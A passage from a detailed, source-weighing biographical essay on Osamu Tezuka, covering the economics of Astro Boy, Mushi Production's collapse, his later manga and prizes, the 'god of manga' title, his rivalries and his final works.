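The only evidence for the second contract is Sudo's memory. It remained secret until 2007, when Tsugata published the story, and Sudo seems to have been the only one of the three still able to tell it. As president of a small company, Tezuka should have noticed an extra million yen a week. Animétudes suggests that Anami and Imai could have passed the money off as other income, since Tezuka paid little attention to the accounts, but this is a guess.

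Nakagawa's reply may depend on the same memory. According to Otaku USA, he argues that Tezuka realised his mistake and raised the price to 1.55 million yen. That equals the original price plus Sudo's million, but in Sudo's version Tezuka knew nothing about the extra million. Ito and Nagao found a much smaller rise, to 750,000 yen around August 1963. Sudo remembered the basic price doubling after the first 26 episodes. At 750,000 yen, and with no second contract, the studio would still have lost between 250,000 and 1.25 million yen on each later episode.

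In spring 1963 Tezuka sold 52 episodes to NBC Enterprises, an arm of the American network, for about 3 million yen each, or about 156 million in all. At the original price, the studio would lose between 23 and 75 million yen on 52 episodes if each cost 1 to 2 million to make. The NBC money would cover that loss at least twice over, even without Sudo's contract, if most of it reached the studio. NBC later bought a second year of episodes but refused a third.

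Mushi Production also kept the copyright, apparently at Tezuka's insistence, and earned money from toys and other goods. Nakagawa and Animétudes both treat this income as very important, but neither gives a figure for it. According to a later Animétudes article, Anami seems to have thought that foreign sales kept the studio's series from losing money. Tezuka's gamble on *Astro Boy* therefore probably paid off, but mainly because of the sale to an American buyer.

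### Did the price hold down everyone else's?

Miyazaki's charge concerns the whole industry, so a profit at Mushi Production would not refute it. If Tezuka's price had become the standard, other studios should have received about the same. *Eightman* and *Wolf Boy Ken*, which both began in 1963, seem to have sold for between 550,000 and 1 million yen an episode, probably still below cost. Animétudes concludes that Tezuka's pricing decision had virtually no effect on budgets. These two prices don't support such a strong conclusion, since buyers who had just paid 550,000 yen for *Astro Boy* had good reason to start negotiating at that price.

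The later prices are much stronger evidence against Miyazaki's view. Mushi Production's *Jungle Emperor* series sold for about 5 million yen an episode in 1965, nine times the first *Astro Boy* price, though it was in colour. According to Tsugata, this was twice what the series cost to make. The head of another studio remembered getting 3 million yen for each episode of a 1964 series, but he also thought this was less than *Astro Boy* sold for, so his memory may be faulty. Any effect Tezuka had on prices in 1963 had largely worn off within about two years.

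Tezuka also paid his own staff well. Yamamoto started on 30,000 yen a month, more than double his pay at Otogi. Toei's usual starting salary for a university graduate seems to have been 12,000 yen, and Miyazaki got 19,500. Nakagawa notes that many of Mushi Production's animators owned cars when a car was still a luxury.

Nakagawa and Animétudes put more of the blame on copyright. Broadcasters and sponsors commissioned the series that followed *Astro Boy*, and the studios that made them gave up the rights. Those studios had only the production fee, with no income from toys or foreign sales to cover a shortfall. This better explains why low budgets hurt for so long, because a studio without rights is worse off whatever fee it receives. Tezuka still bears some of the blame, because he could afford to sell below cost as the owner of the character, while competitors without characters of their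 own could not.

Miyazaki also had personal reasons for disliking the series. Nakagawa thinks Miyazaki, who wanted to make features, blamed Tezuka for drawing Toei towards television, although Toei's management made that decision. In a newspaper interview summarised by Animmunity (2025), Miyazaki admitted he was relieved when Tezuka failed with *Astro Boy*, because it gave him a chance to beat Tezuka. These motives are a reason to check the charge against the accounts, though they don't make it false.

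Either Meiji's payment records for 1963 or the studio's bank statements would settle the question of the second contract. Determining the effect on other studios would require the contracts for the other series of 1963 to 1965, and ideally letters showing whether buyers used Tezuka's price to bargain.

### From colour to bankruptcy

Success made the studio grow quickly. It had 230 employees by autumn 1964, and Tezuka put the peak at 550. The studio hired more staff to make new series, then had to make more series to pay their wages. *Jungle Emperor*, the first Japanese animated series in colour, began in October 1965 with Yamamoto as director.

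Anami, by then managing director, tried to put the finances in order. In September 1966 he moved publishing and copyright into a new company, Mushi Pro Shoji, which also took over the studio's debts, reportedly 150 million yen. A debt that large shows that the expansion had used up most of the *Astro Boy* money. In October Tezuka asked the employees whether they wanted to be a group of artists or a company working at an industrial pace. Yamamoto remembered that most of them were puzzled. Anami died around the end of the year.

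The two new series of 1967 did badly. The audience for *Goku's Great Adventures* fell from about 30% to 20% once a rival show moved into the same slot, and *Princess Knight* never passed 20%. NBC bought neither series. The studio also paid for several pilot films that nobody wanted.

Tezuka then turned to feature films for adults. Accounts of the first, *A Thousand and One Nights* (1969), disagree completely. *History 1960s* calls it a great success, while Windows on Worlds' *Cleopatra*, a review of the film that came next, has it failing at the box office. The figures in Animétudes explain how a successful film could still damage the studio:

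- It took 306 million yen and was the third-biggest film of the year.
- After distribution and printing, 218 million remained.
- Mushi Production received 65 million, against a production cost of 75 million.

The distributor, Nippon Herald, had lent the studio money and in return took 70% of the profits instead of half. An equal split would have brought the studio 109 million yen and turned its loss of 10 million into a profit of 34 million. All these figures come from a novel about the studio that Yamamoto, the film's director, published twenty years later. They are at least consistent with one another, and they explain better than a flop would why Herald asked for another film as soon as this one opened.

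That film was *Cleopatra* (1970). Cartoon Research's *Tezuka's Adult Features* calls it a critical and commercial "bomb", while Animétudes says it did quite well. Neither source gives box-office receipts. Herald ordered a third film a couple of months later, which suggests *Cleopatra* had not lost much money.

By this time many of the staff saw Tezuka as an obstacle. In 1970 the studio adapted a boxing comic by another artist, Tetsuya Chiba, into a series. Tezuka seems to have taken this as a rejection. In March 1971, 119 employees, more than half the workforce, formed a union, and Tezuka had to negotiate with people he regarded as fellow artists. When Kazuko Nakamura, a senior animator and a friend, gave him her resignation, he said he would leave with her.

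Animétudes dates Tezuka's resignation as president of Mushi Production to 21 June 1971, and *History 1970s* gives the same month. Some short accounts date his departure to 1968, probably because he founded Tezuka Productions that January, but he was still president when the union was formed. Even in 1971 he did not leave entirely, since he remained president of Mushi Pro Shoji.

Mushi Pro Shoji went bankrupt on 22 August 1973 with a deficit of nearly 120 million yen. According to the last chapters of Yamamoto's novel, translated in Our Star Blazers' *Eiichi Yamamoto and the end of Mushi Pro*, banks then stopped lending to Mushi Production, and television stations stopped ordering from it. On 26 September the new president, Eiichi Kawabata, told the remaining 47 employees that they would all lose their jobs at the end of October. The studio went bankrupt on 1 November, owing 350 million yen.

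Animétudes lists the 1973 oil crisis among the causes because it raised the price of paper and cels. But the crisis began in October, after Kawabata had announced the dismissals. Some people at the time blamed Yamamoto, whose last film for the studio, *Belladonna of Sadness*, cost 80 million yen and brought in 40 million, a loss equal to about a ninth of the studio's debt.

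## Tezuka Productions, the later works and the title "god of manga"

Tezuka founded Tezuka Productions on 23 January 1968, while he was still president of Mushi Production. The company gives its original purpose as "to produce Manga". The timing suggests that he wanted to keep that work separate because of the studio's finances. Mushi Production's new series of 1967 had done badly, Mushi Pro Shoji was carrying the studio's debts, and Tezuka had been spending his dependable income from comics on animation. Tezuka Productions survived the bankruptcies of 1973 and gave him somewhere to continue working, though there is no evidence that he foresaw the bankruptcies.

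### COM and the answer to gekiga

By 1968 younger readers were turning to gekiga, a movement started by Osaka artists who had grown up on Tezuka's comics. One of them was Yoshihiro Tatsumi, who as a beginner had received advice from Tezuka. From 1964 the magazine *Garo* ran Sanpei Shirato's *Legend of Kamui*, a long, violent story about an outcast ninja. Tezuka's rounded, Disney-like figures looked old-fashioned beside it.

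He responded with his own magazine, *COM*, first published on 25 December 1966. It made room for experimental work, by Tezuka and other artists, that a children's weekly would not have printed. In *God as Man*, an essay on Tezuka's rivalries, Acres traces the magazine partly to jealousy. Tezuka thought Shirato's early comics borrowed from his own, then envied the success of *Kamui* while learning from its scale. Radical students reportedly loved *Garo* and found *COM* ridiculous, though Acres takes this from a Wikipedia article.

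Tezuka's own comics changed at about the same time. Google Arts & Culture's *Tezuka Osamu Revival of the God of Manga*, an exhibit with material from Tezuka Productions, says that he "chased" one boom after another. Shigeru Mizuki's comics had made monsters from Japanese folklore popular, and *Dororo* (1967–68) followed that fashion. Its hero, Hyakkimaru, is born without 48 parts of his body because his father has promised them to demons, and he wins back one part for each demon he kills. Although it ran in a boys' weekly, the story is much darker than the treasure hunts of 1947.

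Tezuka's books for adults were darker. In *Ode to Kirihito* (1970–71), a young doctor investigates a disease in a remote village and catches it. The disease gives him the face of a dog and a craving for raw meat, and his profession rejects him. *Ayako* (1972–73) follows a landowning family after the Second World War. They lock a small girl in a cellar because she has seen evidence of a crime, and she grows up there. Tezuka drew both books with more detail and heavier shadows than his children's comics, although the faces remained recognisably his.

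In *手塚治虫「火の鳥」「Ｉ・Ｌ」と水木しげる「一番病」*, Inui (2018) treats the comics of 1969 as an exchange between the two camps. Inui compares Tezuka's *Phoenix* and *I.L* with a Mizuki story whose title means "number-one disease", and asks whether Gao, a one-armed sculptor in *Phoenix*, is a portrait of Mizuki, who had lost an arm in the war. If so, Tezuka was responding to particular rivals as well as following the market.

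The change drove away longtime fans, who he recalled "hurled abuse at me and left". In August 1970 a welfare council in Fukuoka declared an issue of the weekly *Shonen Champion* harmful to children because of his *Yakeppachi's Maria*, a comic that drew on the fashion for erotic stories. Readers wrote that he was in a rut. His assistants were absorbed in gekiga, and he went to Chiba University for a psychiatric assessment. He later called these years his "winter".

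### Black Jack

*Black Jack*, the series that ended Tezuka's slump, began in *Shonen Champion* in November 1973, the month Mushi Production went bankrupt. According to Google Arts & Culture, the chief editor offered Tezuka one last chance and half expected to see his career end. Each story was self-contained, so the magazine could drop the series at any time, and readers liked being able to start anywhere. EBSCO's *Black Jack (manga)* counts 243 stories between 1973 and 1983. Some lists end the series in 1978, when the regular weekly run stopped.

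Black Jack is a brilliant, unlicensed surgeon who demands enormous fees but often waives them. As a boy he barely survived the explosion of an old military shell, and Dr Honma, the surgeon who saved him, inspired him to take up medicine. Many of the stories are about whether he should save someone at all.

In the story that introduces Black Jack's assistant, Pinoko, a patient has a huge tumour that uses supernatural powers against anyone who tries to remove it. Black Jack removes it and finds that it is the patient's parasitic twin. This is a real but very rare condition in which one twin stops developing in the womb and remains inside or attached to the other, living off its blood supply. Surgeons who remove such a growth may find bones or the beginnings of limbs. Tezuka then departs from real medicine by having Black Jack build the parts into a living girl. The real condition makes the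 operation believable enough for a child to accept Pinoko, and it raises the story's moral question of whether a surgeon may throw away something that might have been a person.

Critics complained about the medicine in *Black Jack*, which was already out of date. Nippon.com's *The Prescience and Universality of Tezuka's Manga Masterpiece "Black Jack"* (2023) reports Tezuka's reply that accuracy was never the aim. He also admitted that his knowledge dated from his student days, and hoped that medical students would not take the series seriously. Some did, including a retiring emergency physician who recalls in *Fudan Zenshin, Kyumeikyukyu* that *Black Jack* was the reason for joining Osaka University's trauma department after graduating in 1982.

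By 1977 Tezuka was drawing six serials at once. They included *The Three-Eyed One* (1974–78), a boys' adventure about lost civilisations, as well as *Phoenix* and *Buddha*, which he had begun before the revival.

### Phoenix, Buddha and Message to Adolf

Tezuka regarded *Phoenix* as his life's work. A first version ran in *Manga Shonen* in 1954–55, and he restarted it in the first issue of *COM*. The phoenix is a firebird whose blood is supposed to give eternal life, and in every age people ruin themselves trying to get it. According to EBSCO's *Phoenix (manga)*, one of the two opening stories is set in Japan around the year 240 and the other in a distant future after civilisation has collapsed. Later chapters alternate between past and future, gradually moving closer together in time. The last was to be set in the present, but Tezuka never drew it. Each chapter has its own plot and mostly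 its own characters, so the existing ones can stand alone.

*Buddha* (1972–83) tells the life of Siddhartha, the founder of Buddhism, as an adventure story. Tezuka mixes historical figures with invented ones, including thieves and slaves, through whom he attacks the caste system. Munson (2021), in *Buddha (manga)*, warns that the mixture of cartoon jokes, philosophy and graphic violence may surprise readers. The film director Jason Andrew Cohn told Wescott (2026), in *Jason Andrew Cohn on TEZUKA! God of Manga*, that he read the book with his son, who enjoyed the action while Cohn followed the philosophy.

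*Message to Adolf* (1983–85) is closer to a conventional thriller, without gods or demons. Its three Adolfs are Hitler and two boys in Kobe, one Jewish and one German-Japanese. The boys are friends until the German-Japanese one goes to a Nazi school. A Japanese reporter connects the three through papers that supposedly prove Hitler had Jewish ancestors. These invented papers drive a plot that runs from the 1936 Berlin Olympics to long after the war. Tezuka had used several crossing plotlines in *Next World* (1951), and here he applied the method to recent history for the adult readers of a general weekly.

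### A return to animation

Tezuka Productions moved into television animation with *Marvelous Melmo* in 1971, and in August 1978 it made Japan's first two-hour animated television special. Tezuka had never been satisfied with the first *Astro Boy* series. The company's colour remake ran on Nippon Television for 52 episodes, from 1 October 1980 to 23 December 1981. He drew the storyboard for the opening episode, wrote several others, and wrote and directed the last. Chinese state television began showing the black-and-white original in December 1980.

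He also returned to the art films that had been Mushi Production's original purpose. Tezuka Productions' English chronology calls them "pilot" cartoons, probably a mistranslation of "experimental", since nobody planned to turn them into series. *Jumping* (1984) lasts about six minutes and shows everything through the eyes of someone who jumps higher and higher, over streets, a city and the sea, and finally into a war. The whole view shifts with every leap, so the animators could not move only a figure over a still background. This is almost the opposite of the limited animation in *Astro Boy*. *Broken Down Film* (1985) imitates a damaged silent western, and its cowboy struggles with scratches, dirt and a picture that slips out of its frame.

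Tezuka worked on these films at much less risk than in the 1960s. They were short, they had no weekly broadcast deadlines, and a successful comics business supported them.

### Prizes and who gave them

Most of Tezuka's main honours after 1969 were for these later works.

| Year | Honour | Awarded for |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Kodansha Publishing Culture Award, children's cartoons | *Phoenix* |
| 1975 | Bungei Shunju Manga Award | *Buddha* and *Idle Animal Essays* |
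| 1977 | Kodansha Manga Award | *Black Jack* and *The Three-Eyed One* |
| 1984 | Shogakukan Manga Award | *A Tree in the Sun* |
| 1984 | Grand Prix, Zagreb animation festival | *Jumping* |
| 1985 | Grand Prix, Hiroshima animation festival | *Broken Down Film* |
| 1986 | Kodansha Manga Award, general category | *Message to Adolf* |
| 1988 | Asahi Prize for 1987 | Contribution to post-war manga and animation |

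*A Tree in the Sun* (1981–86) is a historical comic with one of Tezuka's ancestors, a doctor, as a main character. Tezuka received the Asahi Prize on 29 January 1988. It is probably the best evidence of his standing outside comics, because a national newspaper gives it for achievements in scholarship and the arts.

The publishers' prizes need more care, since publishers could honour their own books. Kodansha published *The Three-Eyed One*, and it had begun publishing Tezuka's complete works five weeks before it gave him its first manga award in July 1977. The novelist Haruka Takachiho, whom Acres quotes, heard from an editor that Kodansha had wanted Tezuka as a judge, but that Tezuka refused to judge a prize he had never won and asked to compete with the younger artists instead. The story is second-hand and appeared nearly fifty years later, and Takachiho still thought the winning comics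 deserved the award. Prizes given to other publishers' books are better evidence of Tezuka's reputation. Bungei Shunju gave its prize to *Buddha*, published by Ushio, and Kodansha later gave its own to *Message to Adolf*, published by Bungei Shunju.

### Where the title came from

The only origin story for the title "god of manga" is undated. The translator Marc Bernabé told it in 2009, and Acres repeats it. In the story, Tezuka met Shotaro Ishinomori at a party soon after a newspaper headline had called Ishinomori "the king of manga", and asked him, "if you are 'the king of manga', then what am I?" Ishinomori froze, then stammered that Tezuka was the god of manga. Tezuka walked off without a word, looking pleased.

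If this story is true, the title began when Ishinomori, the younger man, used it to get out of an awkward question. But the story is his recollection, passed on by two other writers, and the phrase may already have been in use when he said it. The conversation must have happened before Tezuka's death in 1989, and after Ishinomori, who was still a beginner in the mid-1950s, had become famous enough for such a headline. Finding the headline would narrow the date. In English, the phrase was in print by May 2002, when Canada's *National Post* ran an article called "Honouring the God of Comics", which encyclopedia.com lists among its sources. It is still used, as in the title of Cohn's documentary, *TEZUKA! God of Manga*, for which he was raising money in October 2026.

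### Does Tezuka deserve it?

The case for calling Tezuka the "god of manga" starts with how much he drew. Tezuka Productions' *Company Profile* counts about 150,000 pages of comics, 700 titles and 60 animated works. Over 43 years, that is an average of between nine and ten pages every day. The company benefits from a large figure and does not explain whether redrawn versions count twice. Kodansha's complete edition independently supports the scale, though not the exact number. It reached its 300th volume on 3 October 1984, after a little over seven years, averaging more than three volumes a month.

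His influence on other artists matters more than the size of his output, since a large output need not be a good one. Kazuo Umezu, later famous for horror comics, found *New Treasure Island* on a festival stall in his fifth year of primary school and decided to become an artist. Umezu's testimony about the book is more convincing because he later came to dislike Tezuka, whom he suspected of copying a technique from a picture Umezu had sent him. Even the founders of gekiga, who defined their work against Tezuka's comics, had learned from them. UBC Press's summary of *God of Comics*, Natsu Onoda Power's academic study, credits Tezuka with making story comics the mainstream of the industry. This is easier to defend than the comics historian Paul Gravett's claim in *Osamu Tezuka* that the manga and anime industries would not exist today without him, since long comics already had publishers in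 Osaka and readers who wanted them.

One objection is that the title rests on the early children's comics and draws attention away from the later books. Branwyn (2026), in *New documentary explores the astonishing legacy of manga pioneer Osamu Tezuka*, for example, praises the "cinematic page layouts" that helped invent modern manga, which is the familiar argument for *New Treasure Island*. The later work is a stronger argument because Tezuka does not share the credit with Sakai and it does not depend on his being first. In an essay summarised by the website scrmbl, Susanne Phillipps divides his career into a classical period, a "horror-gothic" one and a "historical-realistic" one. Few artists who had defined children's comics in the 1940s were still winning major prizes for adult ones in the 1980s. Cohn noticed the range as soon as he began reading Tezuka, when he went from a story about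 a boy who can stop time to *Gringo*, about a businessman caught up in a South American scandal.

People who call Tezuka the "god of manga" also tend to forget his staff. At his peak, he and his assistants produced more than 600 pages a month, which no one could have drawn alone. One assistant, Shigeto Ikehara, said in a 2020 interview that Tezuka drew 99% of the characters himself. The interview appeared on Tezuka's official website, and the figure leaves out the backgrounds and finishing, which took up much of the assistants' time. Still, it fits the many accounts that Tezuka could not delegate, and it supports treating the comics as his own work. The same is not true of the animation, much of which other people designed, directed and drew.

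The harshest criticism of Tezuka concerns his treatment of rivals. In the early 1950s Eiichi Fukui's judo comic *Igaguri-kun* overtook Tezuka's work in popularity. In *Manga Classroom*, his column for beginners, Tezuka mocked a sequence of increasingly close views, like those Fukui drew, as an example of what not to do. Fukui confronted and threatened him. Tezuka denied the accusation, then gave in. In the next instalment, two shadowy figures force the character representing Tezuka to admit the merits of the style. Tezuka wrote in his autobiography that he had been "extremely jealous of Fukui's drawing".

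He did much the same to Ishinomori in the late 1960s. Ishinomori's *Jun*, a nearly wordless comic about a boy who wants to draw, was winning praise in *COM*. Tezuka wrote to a fan that it was not manga at all, and the fan forwarded the letter to Ishinomori. An editor remembered Tezuka demanding that the series be cancelled because a comic without dialogue was not a comic. The complaint was odd, since Tezuka's own *New Treasure Island* has many silent panels. Ishinomori offered to withdraw the series. Tezuka apologised, saying that he hated himself for what he had done, and *Jun* continued until 1971.

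Tezuka treated colleagues badly in these episodes, as he admitted, but that does not make his comics worse or less influential. The episodes would matter more to the title if he had kept rivals out of print. Fukui got a retraction and *Jun* kept its place, so Tezuka's attacks seem to have done little lasting damage to either rival's work.

### The last drawings

Tezuka went into hospital with abdominal pain in March 1988, had an operation and came home in May. He returned to hospital on 3 October, but travelled to Shanghai in November to judge an animation festival. He had a second operation on 5 December. According to Google Arts & Culture, nobody told him he had stomach cancer, and he did not ask.

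Tezuka continued to draw three serials in his hospital bed: *Gringo*; *Ludwig B*, a life of Beethoven; and *Neo Faust*, a modern version of the Faust legend. *Neo Faust* includes a man who works out that he has terminal cancer, though the people around him have not told him. Tezuka died on 9 February 1989, aged sixty, with all three serials unfinished. He left rough drawings for *Neo Faust* that he had not had time to ink.
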